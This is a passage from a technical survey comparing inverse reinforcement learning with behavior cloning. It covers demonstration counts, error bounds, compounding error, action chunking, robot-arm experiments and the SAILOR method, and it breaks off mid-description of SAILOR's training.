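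The interaction needed to infer a reward can take much longer than recording more demonstrations. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) recorded 225 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a ball in a basket and trained policies on up to 200 of them, or about 57 minutes at 30 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues used 4 million trial steps to infer a reward in a simulated maze. A simulator can run much faster than real time, but a physical robot taking 30 steps a second would need about 37 hours for that many.

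Computation used to be an even bigger obstacle. According to *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020), early IRL methods required too much computation to be practical in large environments because they trained a reinforcement learning agent to convergence after every change to the reward. Adversarial methods such as AIRL avoid this, but they still need a lot of interaction with the environment.

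### When the two approaches solve the same problem

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that IRL and cloning are closer than their procedures suggest. They consider tasks of fixed length. For each candidate reward, the IRL learner's policy is the one that maximizes return plus $\beta$ times entropy, so a larger $\beta$ means more random choices. (The earlier formulas had $\beta = 1$.) The expert doesn't have to behave this way. Their version of IRL, which underlies both causal MaxEnt IRL and GAIL, looks for the reward with the smallest loss

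$$\ell_{\text{IRL}}(r) = J^*(r) - \sum_t r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the most return plus weighted entropy that any policy can expect. The loss is small if no policy could do much better than the demonstrations under that reward.

For a soft-optimal policy, $\beta \log \pi_r(a \mid s) = Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s)$. Add this up along a demonstration. If the starting state is fixed and each action has only one possible result, the values of the later states cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, which leaves

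$$-\beta \sum_t \log \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t) = J^*(r) - \sum_t r(s_t, a_t).$$

The left side is the cloning loss times $\beta$, so the two methods have the same solution if cloning considers only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the IRL learner's set. In the muddy field, with the fitted costs, $J^*$ is -3.07 and the middle route's return is -3.58. The IRL loss for a walk along that route is the difference, 0.51. The cloning loss is also 0.51, or $-\ln 0.6$, because 60 percent of walkers take that route.

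When outcomes are random, the two losses also differ by a term that measures luck. Suppose the ice on a stream holds half the time but held on all three recorded crossings. The IRL loss scores the crossings by how they turned out, so even a reward with an enormous penalty for falling in seems to fit them. The cloning loss accounts for the risk, so the same reward fits poorly, because it would make the decision to cross very unlikely. Luck averages out as the number of demonstrations grows, so the two methods agree in the limit. With limited data, the cloning loss avoids this noise, but unlike the IRL loss it isn't convex, so a search can get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can have both advantages.

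The equivalence also works in the other direction. Any cloned policy $p$ that gives every action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for the reward $r(s,a) = \beta \log p(a \mid s)$, which is like the reward AIRL learns without restrictions. This reward gives every state a soft value of zero, so randomness in the transitions doesn't affect the soft-optimal policy. Cloning with any set of policies is therefore the same problem as IRL with the corresponding set of rewards, however random the dynamics are and however few demonstrations there are. Inferring a reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed only if the learner also knows something about which rewards are plausible.

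### How quickly the error falls

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error by the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. If the candidate rewards are weighted sums of $d$ features, the expert is soft-optimal for one of them and the dynamics are deterministic, then the average error after many demonstrations, $n$, is about

$$\frac{d}{2n}.$$

Earlier guarantees for IRL had a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, under which cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. A rate of $1/n$ reduces that to ten times as many. Foster and colleagues had proved the $1/n$ rate for cloning in 2024, so the new result removes an apparent disadvantage of IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can estimate the reward's weights at a faster rate in this setting.

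In the muddy field, the reward has two weights, one for steps and one for mud. The formula gives an error of about 0.1 after 10 walks and 0.01 after 100. A cloned policy that records how often walkers take each of the three routes has the same error, because three shares that add up to 100 percent also contain two free numbers. With 20 routes, the shares contain 19 free numbers while the reward still has two, so the cloned policy would need about nine and a half times as many walks to reach the same error.

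This advantage depends on walkers caring only about steps and mud. If they also care about shade, the reward learner's error stops falling, and the table of shares eventually becomes more accurate. Some behavior is also simpler to describe as a policy. A walker who turns left at every oak tree follows a short rule, but no combination of steps and mud explains the turns. Computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend IRL when a few reward features describe the expert but the policy is hard to write down. They recommend cloning when a few policy features describe the expert and no reward in the chosen set produces the expert's behavior.

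IRL also uses knowledge of the dynamics, which can help when the user cares about return and doesn't need an exact copy. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of candidate rewards. For the version of IRL above, if the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, the learner falls short of the expert's return by at most

$$\beta\, \Delta_H + 2 \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left| \hat{V}_r(\pi_E) - V_r(\pi_E) \right|,$$

where $\Delta_H$ is the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies and $\hat{V}_r(\pi_E)$ is the average return of the recorded demonstrations under $r$. The demonstrations only have to give a good estimate of the expert's average return under each candidate reward. The learner can calculate its own returns from the dynamics, without copying the details of the expert's movements. This bound shrinks at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ if $\beta$ shrinks along with it, but it can be useful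 even when the expert's exact behavior is too complicated to learn. A cloned policy has no model to check itself against, and in the worst case its loss grows exponentially with the length of the task.

None of these rates include what it takes to learn the dynamics or find the best policy. The IRL problem can be solved by alternating between improving the reward and improving the policy. After $K$ rounds, the best available guarantees bound the optimization error by a quantity proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. On a robot with unknown dynamics, those rounds would also require interaction. The results are purely theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that experiments are needed to show how well they describe practical problems.

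### Is a reward simpler to learn than a policy?

A reward might be easier to learn than a policy, even from the same data, if judging behavior is often easier than producing it, just as checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, where the state is the text so far and each action adds a word or part of a word.

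In preference training, people choose the better of two responses. Developers can adjust the policy directly to favor the chosen responses, or first train a reward model on the choices and then apply reinforcement learning. The two-stage method usually works better, which is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and the responses that the language model generates add none.

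Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same answer if their sets of possible rewards and policies correspond exactly and the optimization is perfect. They also proved a related result for a method that trains a language model to prefer an expert's demonstrations to its own text. With a simple version of the loss, the average update is the same as in cloning, because the model's own samples contribute only a reinforcement learning update in which every response earns the same reward, and that update averages to zero.

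Experiments with language models that learned to summarize text tested why the two-stage method performs better in practice. They produced evidence against three explanations being sufficient on their own: that reinforcement learning keeps the policy closer to the original model, that sampling helps the optimizer, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data. The explanation with the least evidence against it was that the reward is simpler than the policy. A learner can find a simple reward from limited data, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward.

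This is a plausible reason for reward inference to need less data, but preferences are more informative than demonstrations because they also include worse responses. Rewards are also not always simple. The Google Maps reward had 360 million parameters, and Swamy and colleagues themselves note that language model developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy. They claim that training may find a simple reward even when the network could represent a complicated one.

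### Matching the reward without copying the expert

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger theoretical argument. It studies questions that have many correct answers, such as a request for a mathematical proof. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and must then produce any correct answer to each new question. The learner has a finite list of possible marking rules, one of which is right, but knows nothing about how the expert chooses among the correct answers.

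In the extreme case where every answer is correct, the learner can match the expert's reward without any demonstrations. But if there are also infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough to clone the expert, because cloning requires learning how often the expert gives each answer.

Maximum likelihood can fail even at getting a good reward. Suppose a strict rule accepts only the answer 0 and a lenient rule accepts 0 or 1. The strict rule is right, so the expert always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others fits the data perfectly and is consistent with the lenient rule, so maximum likelihood may select it even though it gets every other question wrong.

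Restricting the policies doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each policy chooses with equal probability among the answers that one rule accepts. The correct rule accepts 101 answers and a wrong rule accepts 100, with one answer in common, and the expert always gives that shared answer. The wrong rule's policy assigns the shared answer probability 1/100, while the correct rule's policy assigns it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the wrong rule, and the learner is right 1 percent of the time.

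Joshi and colleagues' algorithm avoids these failures by considering all the rules at once. Each rule starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight. After seeing the expert's answer, it updates each rule's weight $w(r)$:

- If the rule rejects the expert's answer, set $w(r)$ to 0.
- If the rule accepts both answers, leave $w(r)$ alone.
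- If the rule accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's, double $w(r)$.

The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct, but the number of mistakes is still limited. Its answer had at least as much weight behind it as the expert's, so each update removes at least as much weight as it adds. The total never exceeds the starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$, the number of rules. The correct rule always accepts the expert's answer, and its weight doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After $M$ mistakes, therefore,

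$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million possible rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. An ordinary majority vote among the rules that fit the data lacks the doubling step, and its mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules.

This doesn't contradict the equivalence between IRL and cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main results concern how closely a learner reproduces the expert's behavior, while Joshi and colleagues ask only whether the learner's answers are correct. Their expert can also favor some correct answers over others in ways the reward doesn't reflect, so a soft-optimal model may not fit the expert's behavior.

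The result supports making assumptions about the reward, but it gives less support for inferring one. The algorithm never selects a single rule, and Joshi and colleagues argue that recovering the true reward is harder than learning a good policy and impossible from demonstrations alone. The algorithm needs fewer demonstrations but a huge amount of computation, because it stores a weight for every rule. If the rules are the possible settings of a neural network with 32-bit parameters, even one parameter gives more than four billion rules.

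### Direct comparisons

Experiments that compare the two approaches with the same number of demonstrations are fairly rare. An early one comes from Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, who asked whether estimating a reward is worthwhile. They first compared theoretical guarantees. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the decisions in the situations the expert usually meets, it loses at most

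$$\frac{2 R_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in return, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in size for a single step. The guarantee for an IRL method called SCIRL has a similar term plus another for errors in estimating the expert's future features. On this basis, they concluded that estimating a reward only adds errors.

However, the guarantees are too loose to settle the question. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, disagreement on 1 percent of decisions allows a loss of $200 R_{\max}$. That is the largest loss possible, because returns in such an environment range from $-100 R_{\max}$ to $100 R_{\max}$.

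Their experiments favored IRL in many cases. They generated random environments with 50 to 100 states and gave the learners a single recording of 50 to 500 steps. Cloning did well when every action in every state had its own random reward. It did much worse, and IRL had an advantage, when the reward was zero in most places or depended only on the state. This is probably because frequent, varied rewards make the best action depend mostly on what happens immediately, whereas a rare reward requires planning. IRL's advantage was even clearer when the researchers changed the dynamics after the demonstrations.

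The IRL methods had more information than cloning in this comparison, because they had access to the complete dynamics when optimizing their rewards. The cloned policy had a separate table entry for each state, so it had no basis for choosing actions in states that the recording didn't include. Knowing the dynamics can thus replace some demonstrations, but cloning would have done better with a network that generalizes between similar states.

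*Understanding the Relation Between Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Behaviour Cloning* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) examines why recent IRL methods could learn from very few demonstrations when cloning often failed. It generalizes AIRL into a family of methods called f-MAX, which makes the objectives of IRL and cloning easier to compare, and tests the differences on continuous control tasks. One basic difference is that cloning compares the learner with the expert only in recorded situations, whereas AIRL also considers where the learner's own actions lead. AIRL learns this through interaction, so using fewer demonstrations doesn't mean that it uses less data overall.

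### From 12 to 200 demonstrations on one robot arm

Cowling's study measures in unusual detail how many demonstrations cloned policies need on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations and scored 1,340 attempts. Diffusion Policy and ACT, a network that also predicts action chunks, started without any robot training. SmolVLA and π0.5, which are vision-language-action models, had already been trained on recordings of other robot tasks, and π0.5 had seen far more of them than SmolVLA.

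The table shows success rates in the main comparison, with 20 to 50 attempts behind each figure.

| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, opening pause removed | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

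Pretraining helped when demonstrations were scarce. With 12 demonstrations, the pretrained π0.5 got its gripper around the ball in 27 of 40 attempts, while ACT did in 6 of 60. ACT needed between 50 and 100 demonstrations to learn the task, and it then did at least as well as π0.5.

Doubling the demonstrations from 50 to 100 cut ACT's failures from 22 in 40 to 3 in 40, whereas an error proportional to $1/n$ would only halve. Success rates on a single task are a poor test of the theoretical rate because the theory is about how closely the learner's behavior matches the expert's, and a small improvement in aim can turn a missed grasp into a successful one.

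The results for 100 and 200 demonstrations are harder to interpret. Cowling used the same number of training steps for every dataset size, so π0.5 trained on each frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only twice with 200. Its success rate may have leveled off because it needed more training. ACT's lead could also be due to chance, and Cowling tested π0.5 on different days and in dimmer light. Diffusion Policy's drop at 100 demonstrations came mostly from one of its two training runs, whose policy failed all 20 attempts.

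How the policies used the demonstrations sometimes mattered more than how many there were. Most recordings began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved the arm. Diffusion Policy learned to stay still and failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. With the pauses removed, it failed to start in 15 of 150, and its overall success rate rose from 3 to 33 percent. Its action chunks covered only 1.6 seconds, so early in a recording a whole chunk could consist of standing still, even though Chi and colleagues had argued that predicting actions in chunks protects against such pauses. Short chunks can't fully explain the failure, because π0.5 predicted chunks of about the same length and always started.

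The fine-tuning method made an even larger difference. When Cowling trained only a small set of parameters added to π0.5, 0.07 percent of the total, the model succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. With the whole action head trained on the same data, it succeeded in 130 of 200. Someone who had tried only the first method might have blamed the failures on a lack of demonstrations.

### Borrowing demonstrations from other tasks

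*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a larger study by Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), also found an advantage from pretraining. The team trained diffusion policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks, and then fine-tuned them on single tasks. It compared these with diffusion policies trained from scratch on only the single task. In the real-world tests, the evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching.

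On five complex simulated tasks that were new to the pretrained policies, fine-tuning matched training from scratch with less than 30 percent of the demonstrations. On the real-world task of setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations completed more steps than one trained from scratch on all of them. More pretraining data helped most when there were few demonstrations of the new task.

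Pretraining did not always help. When the simulated robot had to turn a cup upside down, a task already in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts and did worse than the policy trained from scratch.

Pretraining reduces only the number of demonstrations needed for the new task. At 17 seconds each, the average length in Cowling's study, the 1,700 hours of pretraining data would hold 360,000 demonstrations. If pretraining reduced the number needed for each new task from 200 to 60, it would take about 2,600 tasks to save that many. A company that shares one pretrained model among many customers might reach that number of tasks. Some tasks may also be impossible to learn without pretraining. In the real-world tests, the policy trained from scratch never set the whole breakfast table.

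Neither robot study tested a method that infers a reward, so they don't show which approach needs fewer demonstrations. But they show that cloning can now learn a new task from fewer demonstrations by drawing on recordings of other tasks, without any interaction. A fair test would therefore have to compare reward inference with a pretrained policy, which makes it harder for reward inference to show an advantage. Developers can also combine pretraining with interaction, because methods such as SAILOR start with a cloned policy and use interaction to improve it.

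## Mistakes, recovery and compounding error

A cloned policy trains on situations the expert got into, but once it is in control, its own actions determine what happens next. If a cloned driver steers slightly too far to the left, the camera shows the road from an angle that no careful driver recorded, so the next steering error is likely to be larger, and the one after that larger still. Most supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because an error on one input, such as a mislabeled photograph, doesn't make the next input harder.

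### How one mistake becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Consider a task of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1 point, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the cloned policy would disagree with the expert at step $t$ if the expert had been in control until then, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average over all steps. Until the first disagreement, the learner is exactly where the expert would be, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the learner may lose a point at every remaining step. Its expected extra cost is therefore at most

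$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2 \varepsilon.$$

For an error of 1 percent per step over 100 steps, the bound is 100 points. That is the most anyone can lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. A policy can actually lose that much if it always gets the first step wrong and the other 99 right. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers from one, the expected loss is

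$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37.$$

The loss would be about 11 points over 50 steps, so doubling the length to 100 steps more than triples the loss. A policy that recovered immediately from every mistake would lose about 1 point over 100 steps.

### Asking the expert for corrections

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gave a better bound that depends on two other quantities. One is $\varepsilon'$, the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the situations the learner itself reaches. The other is $u$, the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards.

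The proof hands control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Let policy $k$ follow the learner for the first $k$ steps and the expert for the rest. Policies $k-1$ and $k$ differ only in who acts at step $k$, so their expected costs differ by at most $u$ times the chance of a disagreement there. Adding up all $T$ differences gives an extra cost of at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon'.$$

If $u = 1$ and the learner makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, it loses at most 1 point over 100 steps. On a wide road, an expert can straighten the car within a few steps, so $u$ is small however long the drive is. On a road along a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, so the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

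Cloning keeps the error low in the expert's situations, which doesn't guarantee a low $\varepsilon'$. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains on the learner's situations too:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

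After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of about $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error any single candidate policy could achieve on all the situations collected. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in the video game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. The Mario expert was a planning program, which can supply actions for any number of situations. A human expert has to judge the right steering angle for many images of a car that the policy is driving badly.

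GAIL and AIRL can also keep error growth linear, without asking the expert anything new. They run the learner in the environment and adjust it until its average score is close to the expert's under every reward in a candidate set. If the set includes the true reward, and the expert leads by at most 0.01 points per step on average under any candidate, the learner falls short by at most 1 point over 100 steps. This holds even if mistakes are hard to undo, though such mistakes may make it harder to match the expert that closely. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), which classifies imitation methods by what they match, notes that this kind of matching requires the learner to generate its own trajectories.

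### When a longer task is no harder

The quadratic bound takes the error per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how well a cloned policy should do after $n$ demonstrations. They studied cloning with the log loss, which is the usual maximum-likelihood objective. If total reward lies between 0 and $B$ and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

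$$V(\pi_E) - V(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{8B \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound doesn't include the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the learner falls short by at most 14 percent of $B$, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof considers whole trajectories. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a trajectory. The loss is then at most $B\rho$. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because both face the same situations until they first disagree. A policy that agrees with the expert throughout most recordings will therefore also agree throughout most of its own runs. An error of 1 percent per step could still make $\rho$ as high as 63 percent over 100 steps, but with enough demonstrations, cloning is unlikely to choose a policy that inaccurate.

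The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The expert is consistent.** If the expert's choices vary, the error may shrink only at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. When every step can earn a point, keeping the loss below a fixed number of points can then take a number of demonstrations proportional to $T^2$.
- **The expert's policy is among the candidates.** Otherwise, the task's length can multiply even a small unavoidable error per step.
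- **All steps share the same parameters.** With a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the task.
- **Total reward is limited.** If each step can earn a point, then $B = T$, and the possible loss grows linearly.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that questions the expert can improve on this linear growth in the worst case. DAgger can still help in some cases, such as when the expert's first action is hard to predict but easy to correct for at the next step. DAgger can then learn just the correction, while cloning has to learn the first action.

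Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, they varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep the expert's total constant. The loss barely changed with length, and in BeamRider it fell somewhat. It rose with length in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences require a more complex policy. The tests were favorable because the experts were neural networks and each learner had the same architecture as its expert. The learner could therefore represent the expert's policy, which nobody can guarantee when the demonstrator is human.

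### Small errors in continuous actions

A cloned policy almost never outputs exactly the same steering angle as the expert. If any difference counts as a disagreement, even a thousandth of a degree, the policy is wrong at almost every step, and the argument about whole trajectories guarantees nothing. With continuous actions, performance depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they can grow exponentially even in seemingly easy conditions. In their setting, disturbances die out by themselves, they also die out when the expert is in control, and the expert's actions change smoothly with the state. The result concerns "simple" policies, which react only to the current state, change smoothly with it, and have the same amount of randomness everywhere. This includes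 ordinary regression policies with smooth networks. For any algorithm that learns a simple policy from recordings alone, there is a problem on which its error is at least proportional to

$$\min\left(1.05^T \varepsilon_n,\; c\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is an error that cloning can achieve on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations, and $c$ is a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

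The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. For example, suppose a small sideways deviation $x$ changes at each step to $(1.4 + a)x$ in system A or to $(-0.9 + a)x$ in system B, where $a$ is the learner's response to the deviation. The expert never drifts sideways, so the recordings don't show which system the learner is in. Choosing $a = -1.4$ removes the deviation at once in A but multiplies it by -2.3 in B. With the best compromise, $a = -0.25$, the deviation still grows in size by 15 percent per step in both systems, so a deviation of 0.001 reaches 1 in about 50 steps. If nobody acted, system A would be stable because a second variable counteracts the drift. But the expert's recorded actions cancel that variable's influence, so a learner that copies them loses its stabilizing effect.

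When the dynamics are unstable, deviations grow unless someone corrects them, and on some problems the error grows at least in proportion to $2^T$ until it reaches a ceiling. No algorithm that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid this, whatever kind of policy it uses, and that includes reward inference without interaction. If the learner knows the dynamics, it can reject policies that fail to correct deviations. It also helps if the demonstrations cover enough of the space around the expert's usual path, because a smooth cloned policy's error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. These lower bounds describe worst cases, and a task such as folding a shirt may not be one.

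Simchowitz and colleagues turned their stable example into a benchmark. With squared-error cloning, deviations built up quickly, and they got worse during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time did better. Executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further and kept the deviations from growing exponentially. Random actions did better than any learned policy because they don't respond to deviations and so can't amplify them.

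The expert in this test was deterministic, so the diffusion policy's advantage didn't come from representing several good options. Pan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on robot benchmarks. Simchowitz and colleagues show that randomness can also help by hedging. In the example with systems A and B, a policy could choose at random between $a = -1.4$ and $a = 0.9$ at each step. In either system, one of these actions removes the deviation completely. After five steps, the deviation has disappeared in 97 percent of runs and grown 64-fold in the rest. The test with the deterministic expert doesn't show whether trained diffusion policies do anything like this.

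Some robot models divide continuous actions into bins to predict them as tokens. Exact agreement with the demonstrator is then possible again, but rounding introduces its own errors. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the dynamics are stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

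### When chunks and noisy demonstrations help

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) identified conditions under which two common practices remove the exponential growth in error. The first is to execute actions in chunks. The policy doesn't react to deviations during a chunk, so stable dynamics have time to shrink them. Suppose deviations shrink by 10 percent per step when left alone, but each new decision can triple them. A policy that decides at every step could multiply a deviation by 2.7 each time. With chunks of 11 actions, the factor is $3 \times 0.9^{11} = 0.94$ per chunk, so the deviation shrinks overall.

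They prove that if the dynamics are stable and the chunks are long enough, the error in the learner's own trajectories is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The theorem also assumes that the policy's chunks are consistent with some model of the dynamics, not necessarily the correct one, in which the policy is stable. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

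The robot has to execute the chunk of actions, not just predict it. On Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task, success depended much more on how many actions the robot executed before choosing again than on how many it predicted. Chunking suits many robot arms because the policy only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller keeps the arm close to them. On the half-cheetah, which has no such controller, chunking made performance much worse.

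The second practice is to add noise while collecting demonstrations, which can help even when the dynamics are unstable. In some demonstrations, researchers add random noise to each action before the robot executes it, but they record the action the expert intended. The expert's responses show the learner how to correct small deviations, and the noise has the largest effect in the directions where errors grow fastest. The other demonstrations have no added noise, so the learner also sees the expert's normal path. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert reliably corrects disturbances, the squared error grows at most linearly with the length of the task. The lower bound for unstable systems doesn't apply here because it assumes demonstrations recorded without added noise.

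On simulated running robots, cloning from these noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger and did not require running the learned policy during training. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones made the policy fail badly when the noise was large. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous tasks, such as those where a small slip could ruin a demonstration.

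Their account of chunks may not explain most of the benefit in practice. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small action errors in 12 simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew. Errors clearly shrank in few states, both when the robot finished its current chunk and when the policy chose a new one. Among states with a clear result, growth was common. A low-level controller that can keep an arm on course can't stabilize a cup slipping out of the gripper.

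*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers a different explanation. The last action in a chunk depends on an observation from several steps earlier, when the robot had probably drifted less and the scene looked more like the demonstrations. Predicting from that older observation can be more accurate than reacting to an unfamiliar new one. This advantage requires reasonably smooth dynamics and an expert whose later actions are predictable from earlier observations, but it doesn't require errors to shrink by themselves.

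### Is policy inference better at recovery?

The theory gives no general reason to expect policy inference to recover better than reward inference. With ordinary recordings and continuous actions, plain cloning is the method most prone to compounding error. Cloned policies recover well when their training data contain examples of recovery, as with the shifted block in Chi and colleagues' tests. Policy inference can therefore be robust to its own mistakes, but only with suitable data, a stable system or an expert who can provide corrections.

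A learner that infers a reward and interacts with the environment experiences its own mistakes and is rewarded for recovering from them. This may be why GAIL did so much better than cloning on the simulated humanoid, which falls over easily. A robot can also use a learned reward to search for a way to recover while it is running. But most of this benefit comes from interaction or a known model of the dynamics, since inferring a reward from recordings alone is subject to the same exponential lower bound as cloning.

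That interaction takes a lot of resources, and training can also be less reliable. Foster and colleagues mention more stable training as a reason to prefer imitation to reinforcement learning. Adversarial methods add another difficulty because the reward changes while the policy learns to maximize it.

A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a learner drives $x$ meters to the right of the expert, and the current reward gives $w$ points per meter to the right. In each round, the reward turns against the learner's position while the learner moves toward higher reward:

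$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1x, \qquad x \leftarrow x + 0.1w.$$

The learner matches the expert when $x$ and $w$ are both zero. But if both are updated at once, $x^2 + w^2$ grows by 1 percent every round. The car swings from side to side, and after 500 rounds the swings are 12 times as wide. A penalty on large rewards can damp them. Practical algorithms include such safeguards, but success still depends on details, such as whether the classifier scores single steps, as in AIRL, or whole trajectories, as in GAN-GCL. DITTO avoids both the changing reward and new interaction with the environment, but it works only if its world model is accurate in the situations that mistakes lead to.

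## Combining a cloned policy with an inferred reward

A cloned policy starts out fairly competent but often can't recover from its mistakes. A learner that practices against an inferred reward can learn to recover, but it needs a lot of interaction to become competent. SAILOR, which Jain, Mohta and colleagues introduced in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025), combines the two approaches by cloning a diffusion policy, inferring a reward from the same demonstrations, and using a Dreamer world model to search for small corrections to the policy's plans.

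### How SAILOR corrects a plan

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a can, but the gripper is coming down two centimeters too far to the left. No demonstration shows this mistake, so the cloned policy may carry on and miss. SAILOR handles each time step as follows:

1. The diffusion policy proposes a plan of eight actions.
2. The planner draws 256 random corrections from a bell curve centered on zero and adds each one to the plan.
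3. The world model predicts the states that each corrected plan would lead to.
4. The inferred reward and a critic score those states.
5. The planner shifts the bell curve toward the best corrections and draws again, for six rounds in total.
6. The robot executes the first action of the resulting plan, looks at the scene again and returns to step 1.

The score of a corrected plan is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{7} \gamma^h\, r(z_{t+h}) + \gamma^8\, V(z_{t+8}),$$

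where $z$ is an imagined state, $r$ is the inferred reward, $V$ is the critic's estimate of later rewards, and $\gamma = 0.997$. A correction of two centimeters to the right leads to imagined states with the can between the gripper's fingers. Those resemble the demonstrations, so the plan scores well.

SAILOR trains five critics and lowers a plan's score when they disagree, which discourages plans that end in unfamiliar states.

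### Three phases of training

The reward network learns to score the expert's states above the learner's. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[r(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r(z)],$$

plus a penalty that keeps training stable. If the gripper holds the can in 60 percent of the expert's states and 30 percent of the learner's, the loss falls by 0.3 for every point by which holding the can outscores not holding it. Once the learner also holds the can 60 percent of the time, the loss no longer depends on that difference.

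During a warm-up at the start of training, the cloned policy acts in the environment for about a fifth of the interaction budget, and the world model, reward and critics train on an equal mix of demonstrations and the policy's attempts. The world model learns to predict images and when episodes end, but it receives no rewards from the environment.

In the second phase, the whole system practices for 3,500 steps at a time and then updates its networks. The reward network gets one update for every 100 world model updates, so that the critics can keep up with the changing reward.

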